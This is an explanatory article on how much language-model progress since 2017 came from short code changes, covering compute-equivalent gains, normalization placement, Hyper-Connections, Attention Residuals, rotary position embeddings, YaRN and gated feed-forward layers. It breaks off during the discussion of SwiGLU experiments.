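# How much of language model progress since 2017 came from short code changes

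## What counts as a short code change and how gains are measured

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next. These models have improved greatly since 2017, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the progress to compute (the hardware and arithmetic used to train and run them), algorithms and data. Many of the best-known algorithmic changes take only a few lines of code in a training program. Some move a single operation, and one changed little more than the ratio between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. People disagree about how much of the improvement came from such changes, partly because they measure it differently and count from different starting points.

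### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokenizer for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The average error over a large body of text is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and lower is better. After each batch of training text, a rule called an optimizer uses the errors to adjust the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. Large models have many billions of parameters.

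*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate the arithmetic needed for training. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token. Working backwards through the network to find the corrections takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

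Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute. In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute, if allocated well, multiplies the loss by about 0.89. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this result matters because of the law's range rather than the size of its exponent, since the law holds over so many orders of magnitude that small models can be used to predict the performance of a large one.

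The loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Many later studies therefore estimate a floor, the irreducible loss, and fit the power law only to the part above it, the reducible loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated a floor of 1.9 for small models trained on web text and found that the reducible loss of a modern design fell as C^−0.093.

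### The LSTM and the Transformer

Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes tokens one after another and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. Learned gates set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new token to write in and how much to pass on. Information from a thousand tokens back has to remain in the state through a thousand updates. Since each step depends on the result of the one before, the hardware can't process all the tokens of a passage at once during training.

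The Transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, removed both restrictions. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of identical blocks, each with two layers. In the attention layer, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores a token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. A fourth matrix processes the result. Information from a thousand tokens back can therefore reach the current token in a single step.

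The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, usually to four times its width, a simple nonlinear activation function is applied to each entry, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original width. For vectors of width d, Kaplan and colleagues count 4d² parameters in the attention matrices and 8d² in the feed-forward matrices, so the feed-forward layer holds two-thirds of a standard block's parameters.

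Each of the two layers adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. The running sum passed up through the stack is called the residual path. Normalization steps rescale vectors to a standard size to keep the numbers within bounds. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the model also needs a way to mark position.

This layout largely explains why so many improvements are short. Software libraries already contain the code for matrix multiplication and for calculating corrections, so the code left to write is a compact description of the block. In that description, the placement of the normalization step, the activation function and the marking of position each take one line or a few.

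### Length, cost of discovery and scale

The literature has no standard definition of a short code change. Here it means an edit of at most a few dozen lines to a training program, not counting libraries, data or the research needed to find it. This definition is generous, since one line can call thousands of lines of library code. The Transformer is a borderline case. An attention layer takes a couple of dozen lines with today's libraries, but replacing an LSTM with a Transformer means rewriting the code that defines the whole model.

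The length of a code change is a poor guide to how much compute it took to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used in the experiments behind 36 innovations in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Those in the paper on RMSNorm, which drops the mean subtraction from an older normalization step, used 1.4 × 10²⁰, more than three times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. Among the rest, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year.

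Barnett notes that his totals also understate what the research required, because they cover only published experiments. If a team tries fifty one-line edits and keeps one, a full count would include the other forty-nine. His totals also leave out later work, often by other groups, to confirm that an innovation still helps in larger models.

A short code change can be expensive to find and bring little gain until training runs are large. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, changes very little code. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training such models, says researchers probably took until 2022 to make the correction because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required a series of expensive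 runs.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that a change could make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that screens ideas on small models would discard such a change. Research may also be biased towards large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods that favour large runs because budgets were growing, and that with fixed budgets they might have found better methods for small ones.

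### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare different kinds of improvement, such as a new activation function and a new optimizer, by converting the gain from each into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) does this for improvements that developers add after the main training. If a smaller model with the improvement outperforms a larger model without it, the ratio of the larger model's training budget to the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain.

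Gundlach and colleagues replaced this single ratio with a function of compute. If an old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain over the old one at that budget. A value of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

A change is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every budget, and scale-dependent if it varies with the budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a method with a 2× gain at 10¹⁵ FLOPs. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the gain would still be 2× if the method is scale-invariant, but might be 1,000× if it is scale-dependent. One experiment at any size is enough to measure a scale-invariant gain, provided the experimenter already knows that it is scale-invariant. Measuring a scale-dependent gain requires experiments at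 many sizes.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a graph of capability against training compute to distinguish two kinds of improvement. A scale-invariant improvement shifts the whole line to the left, while a scale-dependent one can change its slope.

The algebra is short. Let the reducible loss of the old method be p × C^−a and that of the new method q × C^−b. Setting the two equal at different budgets and solving for the ratio of the budgets gives

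f(C) = (p/q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

The gain is constant when the exponents a and b are equal, because the last factor is then 1, and grows with compute when b is larger. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, which makes the gain proportional to C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget then multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9, with no change to the code. But they fitted both exponents to models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying this rate to models of the size that companies sell is a long extrapolation.

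The same exponent converts small differences in loss into compute. If reducible loss falls as C^−0.093, a change that lowers it by 1% is worth about 11% more compute, because 0.99^(−1/0.093) ≈ 1.11. For a model with a loss of 3.4 and a floor of 1.9, that 1% is a drop from 3.400 to 3.385. A change worth a doubling of compute would lower the reducible loss by only about 6%. Small differences in loss can therefore be worth a good deal of money, and small errors in measuring the loss can produce large errors in the estimated gain.

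The exchange rate between loss and compute also varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.154 for the Chinchilla study, which used different text and a different tokenizer. With that exponent, a 1% lower reducible loss corresponds to about 7% more compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power law to the total loss, without a floor, and got an exponent of 0.050. On their curve, a 1% lower total loss corresponds to about 22% more compute.

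This measure works poorly or not at all for some improvements. Losses are comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer and are tested on the same text, so gains from better tokenizers and better data are hard to measure. If the old method levels off before it reaches the new method's loss, no amount of compute closes the gap, and the gain has no finite value. FlashAttention, a faster routine for computing attention, saves machine time but does not reduce the number of operations, so it shows no gain when compute is measured in FLOPs.

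The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han make a similar but broader objection in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They argue that changes to the model mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, because they prevented the failures that stop big training runs. A test on small models, where those failures seldom occur, would undervalue such changes.

### Two starting points

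"Since 2017" is ambiguous because the Transformer dates from that year. A count can start from the LSTM and include the Transformer as a gain, or start from the first Transformer and include only later gains.

A thought experiment from Byrnes shows how much the measured gain depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 model sizes and 10N times as efficient at 2025 sizes, and no algorithms change in between. Anyone who measures against the LSTM will still record a tenfold gain over the period, all of it from a switch made at the start.

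Gundlach and colleagues calculated gains for a similar case, a series of Transformers with mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward blocks. They assumed that each model in the series gets more compute than the last. The compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when the models are compared with an LSTM. When the same models are compared with an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at 2×, a value taken from earlier studies.

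Gains therefore need to be measured twice, once from the LSTM and once from the Transformer, and short code changes make up a very different share of the total each time. Most of them came after the Transformer, so a count from the LSTM also includes the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, a much larger change that is worth more as compute increases.

The measured gain also depends on how well the old method was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues first trained a small LSTM with the settings that a 2017 study recommended for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. When they turned dropout off, the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. If they had left it on, they would have credited that difference to the Transformer.

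### Four accounts of the gains

Byrnes argues that the Transformer was the great advance and that later work on the core learning method, apart from the Chinchilla correction, produced refinements worth perhaps tenfold in all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a steady stream of "compute multipliers" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), many small, some medium-sized and occasionally a very large one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they can account for to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both of which became more valuable as budgets grew.

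The remaining account disputes the label "algorithmic progress", which usually covers any improvement that compute doesn't explain, including better data as well as better code. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued from his experience in the field, without detailed evidence, that much of this improvement comes from data. Patel and Han reached a similar conclusion a year later by training models with old and new recipes on old and new text datasets.

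## Where normalization and residual connections are placed

The 2017 Transformer normalizes a token's vector after each layer has added its output to it, an order called post-norm. If x is the token's vector, F is an attention or feed-forward layer and Norm is the normalization step, post-norm is

x' = Norm(x + F(x)).

The later order, pre-norm, normalizes only the copy that the layer reads:

x' = x + F(Norm(x)).

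Switching to pre-norm means replacing `x = norm(x + f(x))` with `x = x + f(norm(x))` in the code. Pre-norm also needs one extra normalization after the last layer, because nothing else rescales the running sum before the model predicts a token. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard.

### The path for gradients

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. The program computes gradients backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's derivative in turn. If these factors shrink the gradient, the early layers learn very slowly, and if they enlarge it, training can diverge.

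Under pre-norm, layers only ever add to the residual path, so the vector after L layers is

x_L = x_0 + F_1(Norm(x_0)) + … + F_L(Norm(x_{L−1})).

The derivative of step k is I + J_k, where I is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and J_k is the derivative of that step's branch. To carry the gradient from the top back to an early layer, the program multiplies these factors together, (I + J_L)(I + J_{L−1}) and so on. The expanded product is I plus terms that each contain one or more J's. The I term therefore carries the gradient at the top to every layer unchanged, however many layers lie between.

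Under post-norm, each factor becomes N_k(I + J_k), where N_k is the derivative of the normalization step. Every term in the product now contains all the N's, even the term for the direct path, which bypasses every layer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that N_k scales a gradient by roughly √d divided by the length of the vector entering the normalization, where d is the vector's width. At the start of training, a normalized vector has a squared length of d, and a feed-forward layer adds d/2 on average, which brings the total to 1.5d. Going back through the normalization therefore multiplies the gradient on the direct path by about √(2/3), or 0.82. Twelve such steps leave 9% of that gradient, and twenty-four leave less than 1%. The normalizations after the attention layers can shrink it further. The branches carry gradient too,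 so the total gradient shrinks more slowly than the part on the direct path.

### Warm-up and the evidence for pre-norm

Several groups used pre-norm in 2018 and 2019 to train deeper models, before Xiong and colleagues studied it, but those groups kept a precaution called warm-up. During warm-up, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, starts near zero and rises linearly to its maximum over the first few thousand steps. Xiong and colleagues asked why Transformers need warm-up and whether pre-norm removes the need.

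"On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" analyses a simplified model at initialization, with a single attention head that weights all tokens equally. Under post-norm, the model's d-dimensional vectors have the same expected squared length at every depth. Under pre-norm, the expected squared length grows with depth and lies between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d after l blocks. The final normalization divides by this growing length, which also shrinks the gradients. For the last feed-forward matrix in a stack of L blocks, the upper bound on the gradient's size is of order d√(ln d) under post-norm, for any L, and d√(ln d / L) under pre-norm.

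An upper bound can't show that a gradient is large, so much of the argument depends on the measurements. In translation models with 6 to 14 blocks in each half, the size of this gradient, averaged over ten random seeds, stayed at about 1.6 under post-norm but fell as the models got deeper under pre-norm. In the six-block model, gradients also grew towards the output under post-norm but were nearly level across the blocks under pre-norm.

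The first training experiments used about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. With the Adam optimizer, the post-norm model scored 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with 4,000 steps of warm-up. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005 and 2.77 at 0.001. The pre-norm model scored about 34 without warm-up, and its ninth checkpoint was nearly as good as the post-norm model's fifteenth.

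The team then trained BERT, a 12-block model that fills in missing words, on about 3.4 billion words. Pre-norm trained without warm-up at a learning rate of 0.0003. Post-norm diverged at that rate and needed 0.0001. One version reached a validation loss of 1.69 after 500,000 updates, and the other reached a similar loss after 700,000. The faster version was almost certainly pre-norm. The paper's text labels it post-norm, but also presents the result as a 40% speed-up for pre-norm.

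Other researchers question the explanation more than the result. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work that found no gradient imbalance in the post-norm encoder, the half of a translation model that reads the source text. That work attributes the trouble to an amplification effect, in which post-norm's heavier reliance on the branches makes a small change in the parameters shift the output further. Adam also divides each gradient by its recent size, so a large gradient doesn't by itself produce a large step. The trouble isn't confined to the start of training, either. In *Transformers without Tears*, Nguyen and Salazar (2019) trained English–Vietnamese translation models and saw sharp spikes in the post-norm gradients even near the end. Pre-norm learned faster and stayed ahead throughout.

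### Saving compute or making training possible

When a model trains successfully with either pre-norm or post-norm, pre-norm saves compute. In one comparison, pre-norm reached the same quality at the ninth checkpoint instead of the fifteenth, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7. For BERT, it took 500,000 updates instead of 700,000, a gain of 1.4. The BERT gain includes the effect of a learning rate three times as high, which is fair to credit to pre-norm only because post-norm couldn't train at that rate.

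If the post-norm version doesn't train, the gain has no finite value, and the benefit is that a certain model becomes possible.

Which of these benefits pre-norm brings depends on the rest of the training recipe. In the translation experiments, post-norm with warm-up, which is also a short code change, reached about the same final score as pre-norm without warm-up. Xiong and colleagues found a similar overlap with RAdam, a variant of Adam designed to replace warm-up. It greatly improved the post-norm model but made little difference to the pre-norm one. Multiplying separately measured gains from pre-norm, warm-up and RAdam would therefore count the same improvement up to three times.

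Whether a placement works also depends on scale. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a hybrid with post-norm on its feed-forward layers. It worked at 1.2 billion parameters and 24 blocks but diverged at 3 billion parameters and 28 blocks with each of three random seeds. The result fits Patel and Han's point that tests on small models undervalue changes of this kind.

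### RMSNorm and query-key normalization

The normalization step itself has also changed. Layer normalization, which the original Transformer uses, takes a vector v with mean μ and standard deviation σ across its entries and returns

LayerNorm(v) = γ(v − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are learned. In 2019 Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich proposed RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and β and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

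RMSNorm(v) = γv / √(mean of vᵢ²).

With γ at 1 and β at 0, layer normalization turns (2, 4, 6, 8) into about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns the same input into about (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46). Zhang and Sennrich reported that models with RMSNorm performed about as well as models with layer normalization and ran faster.

Dropping the mean subtraction does little harm because the neighbouring layers can compensate. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in a derivation in *Hyper-Connections* that the layer before a normalization can absorb the subtraction of the mean, and the layer after it can absorb the learned scale and shift. RMSNorm mostly saves machine time. Normalization is a tiny part of the arithmetic in a Transformer, so RMSNorm, like FlashAttention, shows almost no gain when compute is measured in FLOPs.

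Query-key normalization adds a step inside the attention layer. Attention scores a query q against a key k by their dot product, divided by the square root of their width h. The modified version normalizes both vectors first:

score = RMSNorm(q) · RMSNorm(k) / √h.

Before any learned scaling, each normalized vector has length √h, so the dot product can't exceed h and the score can't exceed √h. For vectors of width 64, the limit is 8. Ordinary attention has no such limit, so one score can grow far beyond the others. Nearly all the weight then goes to a single token, and the gradient through the other scores almost vanishes.

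Alex Henry and colleagues proposed this two-line change in 2020 for translation and reported modestly better translations between languages with little training text. It later became better known for stabilizing training. A Google team used it in 2023 to keep a 22-billion-parameter image model from diverging, and Zhu and colleagues added it to their image-generation models for the same reason.

### Weak deep layers

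Pre-norm has a drawback that follows from the same arithmetic as its benefit. The vector on the residual path grows with depth, but each layer takes a normalized copy as input and adds an output of roughly constant size, so later layers change the vector proportionally less. If each block adds d to the squared length, the middle of the range that Xiong and colleagues derived, the first block doubles it, while the fiftieth adds only 2%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the same problem, which *Attention Residuals* calls dilution.

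Zhu and colleagues compared each layer's input with the previous layer's in a trained model with one billion parameters. The inputs were highly similar under pre-norm, which suggests that many layers change their input only slightly. A deep layer that does this still uses as much compute as any other. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) adds that a pre-norm model may be less expressive than a post-norm one if it comes to depend too much on the shortcut.

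The simplest fixes add more normalization. *NormFormer* (2021) reports that pre-norm gradients are larger in early layers than in late ones, the opposite of the imbalance under post-norm, and adds three normalization operations to each block to even them out. Sandwich normalization normalizes both before and after each layer. ResiDual runs a pre-norm path and a post-norm path side by side. When Zhu and colleagues tested ResiDual on their one-billion-parameter model, it led early in training but ended with a higher loss than plain pre-norm, 2.825 against 2.811.

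### Hyper-Connections

Hyper-Connections, which Zhu and colleagues developed at ByteDance, let training choose the strength of the connections. The method keeps n copies of each token's vector, h₁ to hₙ, usually with n = 4. At each layer it does the following:

1. It forms the layer's input as a weighted sum of the copies, h₀ = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ.
2. It runs the attention or feed-forward layer F once, on h₀.
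3. It mixes the copies with one another and adds the layer's output to each in a different amount: h'ⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼhᵢ + bⱼF(h₀).

After the last layer, the model sums the copies into one vector. With one copy and every weight fixed at 1, this is pre-norm. Post-norm is also a special case, with weights determined by the sizes of the vectors. In the static version, the weights a, r and b are ordinary learned numbers. In the dynamic version, they also vary slightly with each token's vectors. Both versions start out equivalent to pre-norm.

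The team trained models with and without the method on 500 billion tokens each. With four copies and dynamic weights, they report these results:

| Model | Drop in validation loss | Extra operations per token | Extra training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.030 | 0.20% | 26% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.022 | 0.15% | 28% |
| Mixture of experts, 1.3 of 7 billion parameters active | 0.028 | 0.21% | 10% |

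The paper's best-known result, 1.8 times faster convergence, is for its mixture-of-experts model only. That model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, also rose from 41.8% to 47.8%. The ordinary seven-billion-parameter model gained less, with its average score over several benchmarks rising from 70.1% to 71.0%. Its loss fell by 0.85%, equivalent to a little under 20% more compute on the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, though they fitted that curve to different text with a different tokenizer. Its training loss did not spike, while the baseline's spiked often, so the method may also make training more stable.

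Most of the gain comes from mixing the copies. With a single copy, the one-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the baseline. With four copies but fixed input and mixing weights, its loss was 0.021 higher than with learned weights. With the learned weights, layers drew mainly on the layers just before them, as under post-norm, but also on a few of the earliest layers, as under pre-norm.

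The published PyTorch class takes about 40 lines, which is near the upper limit for a short code change. The method adds almost no FLOPs but needs extra memory, which a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOPs would miss. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Frac-Connections* that the wider state increases memory access. They propose splitting the existing vector into parts instead of copying it, which keeps some of the benefit. They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter mixture of experts with up to three trillion tokens.

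DeepSeek's variant, *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, addresses stability. The original method places no limit on the mixing weights r, and a long chain of unrestricted mixing steps can enlarge or shrink the signal, much as the chain of normalizations does to the gradient under post-norm. *Resource-efficient Semantic Coding Schemes with Manifold-constrained Hyper-connections* (2026) explains that DeepSeek requires the mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to one. Mixing then redistributes the copies without changing their sum, and a product of any number of such matrices is also doubly stochastic. Only the layers' additions change the sum as it passes up the stack, which restores pre-norm's unbroken path. The attention and feed-forward layers still work at the original width, so the wider path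 adds little compute, as *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) notes.

### Attention Residuals

The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI replaced the running sum altogether. In *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each layer looks back over the outputs of all earlier layers for the same token and chooses how much of each to read. Let v₀ be the token's initial vector and vᵢ the output of layer i. The input to layer l is

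Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(w_l · RMSNorm(vᵢ)),

where the sum runs over everything before layer l and the weights α add up to one. The query w_l is a single learned vector for each layer. The weights still differ from token to token, because they depend on the outputs themselves.

*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) specifies that the queries start at zero, so every earlier output initially gets the same weight. At first, the layer's input is therefore the average of the earlier outputs, whereas in pre-norm it is their sum. The two differ only in length, and the normalization at the start of the layer removes that difference. Training begins from what is in effect an ordinary pre-norm network and departs from it only where that lowers the loss.

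The full version must keep every earlier output in memory, up to 97 vectors per token for a stack of 96 layers. The block version adds up outputs as usual within each group of layers and applies attention only to the group totals. Sebastian Raschka's explainer *Attention Residuals* reports about eight groups in the large experiments, which reduces storage to about nine vectors per token.

Chen and colleagues report that the block version matches a baseline trained with 1.25 times the compute. They also used the method in a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Layer outputs and gradients became more even across depth, and scores rose on every task they tested. They describe the overhead as minimal, but the block version relies on special handling of memory and communication between machines, so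 implementing it takes much more work than the short equation suggests.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a later paper from another team, reports that the method lowered loss by about 0.017 on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised the score on a test of grade-school mathematics by 4.9 points. A simple implementation of the full version would have tripled the memory for saved intermediate results, but the team avoided any increase by using blocks and recalculating the attention outputs when needed. But Zhao and colleagues found both Attention Residuals and a partial version of Hyper-Connections worse than the ordinary residual path at 1.2 billion parameters.

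## Rotary position embeddings and gated layers

Short code changes have also altered how the two layers in each block work. Most current models encode word order in the attention layer by rotating vectors, and pass the signal in the feed-forward layer through a gate.

### Why attention needs positions

Without position information, the dot product of a query and a key depends on the two tokens but not on their positions, and the order of the values doesn't affect their weighted sum. A single attention layer therefore gives "today" the same output in "dog bites man today" and "man bites dog today".

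The 2017 Transformer computes a vector from each token's position and adds it to the token's vector before the first block. *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces the formula, in which entry 2i of the vector for position pos is sin(pos/10000^(2i/d)). GPT-3 instead uses a separate learned vector for each position.

Both methods mark a token's absolute position, which often means little. Developers join short texts and cut long ones to fill a training window, so the 500th token may open one text or fall in the middle of another. The distance between two tokens is more informative, so Google's T5 model adds a learned number to each score based on that distance. According to *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 blog post from EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, this requires the full table of scores between all pairs of tokens, which many more efficient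 forms of attention never compute.

### Rotating queries and keys

Jianlin Su developed a different method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), in a series of blog posts and then, with colleagues, in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, so position affects their dot product only through the distance between them.

The simplest case has vectors with two entries. Their dot product is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone and changes only the angle. Let R(a) be the matrix that turns a vector through the angle a, so that (x, y) becomes (x cos a − y sin a, x sin a + y cos a). RoPE turns a query q at position m through mθ and a key k at position n through nθ, where θ is a fixed angle. The score becomes

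R(mθ)q · R(nθ)k = qᵀR(mθ)ᵀR(nθ)k = qᵀR((n − m)θ)k.

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, and successive rotations add their angles. Only the difference between m and n remains.

Take θ = 30°, q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1):

| Positions of query and key | Rotated query | Rotated key | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−1.00, 0.00) | 0.87 |
| 12 and 10 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.87 |
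| 5 and 4 | (−0.87, 0.50) | (−0.87, −0.50) | 0.50 |

Moving both tokens seven places along turns both vectors by another 210°, so the angle between them stays the same. Moving only the key changes that angle and therefore the score.

In a real model, RoPE splits each query and key of width h into h/2 pairs of entries and rotates each pair at its own speed, θ_j = 10000^(−2j/h), for j from 0 to h/2 − 1. The full dot product is the sum over the pairs, so it too depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them. With a width of 128, the fastest pair turns 57° per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens, which helps the model tell neighbouring tokens apart. The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle, so it can represent long distances.

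With PyTorch's functions imported by name, the calculation fits in three lines, which the model applies to both queries and keys:

```
angle = position[:, None] * 10000 ** (-arange(0, h, 2) / h)
a, b = x[..., 0::2], x[..., 1::2]
x = stack((a*cos(angle) - b*sin(angle), a*sin(angle) + b*cos(angle)), -1).flatten(-2)
```

EleutherAI published a PyTorch version of rotary position embeddings (RoPE) that has just under 30 lines, many of which only store the sines and cosines for reuse. RoPE adds no learned parameters.

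### The first independent test

*RoFormer* offered modest evidence for rotary position embeddings. According to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), the rotary model translated better than the original Transformer and learned faster than BERT in pretraining, but clearly beat BERT on only three of six language tasks.

EleutherAI then compared RoPE with learned absolute positions and with T5's method. It trained a small model with GPT-3's settings, and a larger one with similar settings in a separate codebase. The final validation losses were:

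| Position method | About 125 million parameters, 30 billion tokens of OpenWebText2 | About 1.4 billion parameters, 8 billion tokens of the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5 relative | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

In the larger test, the model with RoPE learned about 30% faster than the one with learned absolute positions and 10–20% faster than the one with T5's method. EleutherAI didn't report how much results varied between random seeds, but RoPE did better in both codebases and on both datasets, and also in small tests with a form of attention that needs less compute.

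These runs also show that using another study's scaling curve to convert a drop in loss into a compute saving is unreliable. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the drop from 2.240 to 2.173 would correspond to about 1.8 times the compute. EleutherAI's own training curves suggest about 1.3 times. The larger model had been trained on only about six tokens per parameter, a stage when loss still falls quickly, so a fairly small amount of extra training can make up a large difference in loss.

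Unlike the older position vectors, RoPE acts in every layer. EleutherAI measured an overhead of 1–3% of running time once the software had fused the operations. In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe RoPE as a core component of modern Transformers but argue that people often overlook the overhead from splitting and rejoining vectors, which uses the hardware inefficiently. They rewrite RoPE as matrix multiplications that give the same result faster.

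### Stretching the context window

A model's context window is the longest passage it can process. RoPE's scores depend only on distance, yet a model trained with it on passages of 4,096 tokens usually fails on much longer ones. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of this failure to the pairs that rotate slowly. With a head width of 128, 18 of the 64 pairs don't complete a full turn within 4,096 tokens. Longer distances produce angles in these pairs that did not occur in training.

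An early remedy, position interpolation, divides every position by s, the ratio of the new window to the old. With s = 2, token 8,192 gets the angles that token 4,096 had before. But this also slows the fast pairs. With s = 16, neighbouring tokens differ by less than 4° in the fastest pair instead of 57°, so the model loses its best way to tell them apart. Peng and colleagues report that, even with further training, earlier users could extend a window only about eightfold before the output got worse.

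YaRN treats each pair according to r, the number of full turns it makes within the old window. For Meta's Llama models, the rule is

θ' = (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ, with γ = (r − 1)/31, held between 0 and 1.

YaRN leaves the speed of pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged, slows pairs that make less than one turn by the full factor s, and uses a blend of the two speeds for the rest. With a head width of 128 and a window of 4,096 tokens, 21 pairs keep their speed, 18 slow down fully and 25 fall in between. YaRN also multiplies the rotated queries and keys by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, which makes attention more selective. For s = 16, this multiplier is 1.28. Because it applies to both queries and keys, the scores grow by a factor of 1.63. A program can build both adjustments into its stored sines and cosines without changing the attention code.

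The team stretched Llama 2 from 4,096 tokens to about 64,000 with 400 steps of further training on books, and to about 128,000 with 200 more. For the seven-billion-parameter model, both stages together took 384 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. The team measured the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, on ten long documents. At the full 128,000 tokens, the second-stage model had a perplexity of 2.37, compared with more than 10 for the first-stage model, whose window was shorter than that.

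The longer window lowers performance on ordinary tasks. Peng and colleagues call the loss minimal, but the larger model, with 13 billion parameters, fell from 55.8% to 51.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Measured on short passages, YaRN would therefore have no compute-equivalent gain, or a small loss. The measure doesn't work for very long documents, because more training on short passages is unlikely to give a model a longer window. YaRN requires only a few lines of code and little extra compute for training, but the measure misses most of what it adds.

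### A gate in the feed-forward layer

The original feed-forward layer computes max(0, xW₁)W₂ for a token's vector x. Its activation function, max(0, z), is known as ReLU and sets negative entries to zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half with a product of two branches:

SwiGLU(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

and ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. The Swish branch acts as a gate on the other. When z is 2, Swish returns 1.76 and lets the other branch's entry through enlarged, and when z is −2, it returns −0.24 and mostly suppresses it. A sister version, GEGLU, uses a similar curve called GELU. In code, `w2(relu(w1(x)))` becomes `w2(silu(w(x)) * v(x))`, where `silu` is PyTorch's name for Swish.

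The gate adds a third matrix, so Shazeer cut the width of the expanded vector by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. With token vectors of width 768, the old layer (2 × 768 × 3,072) and the new one (3 × 768 × 2,048) both have 4,718,592 parameters.

Shazeer tested the layers in a T5 model that learns to restore missing stretches of text. He also trained four shorter runs of each version to measure the spread between runs:

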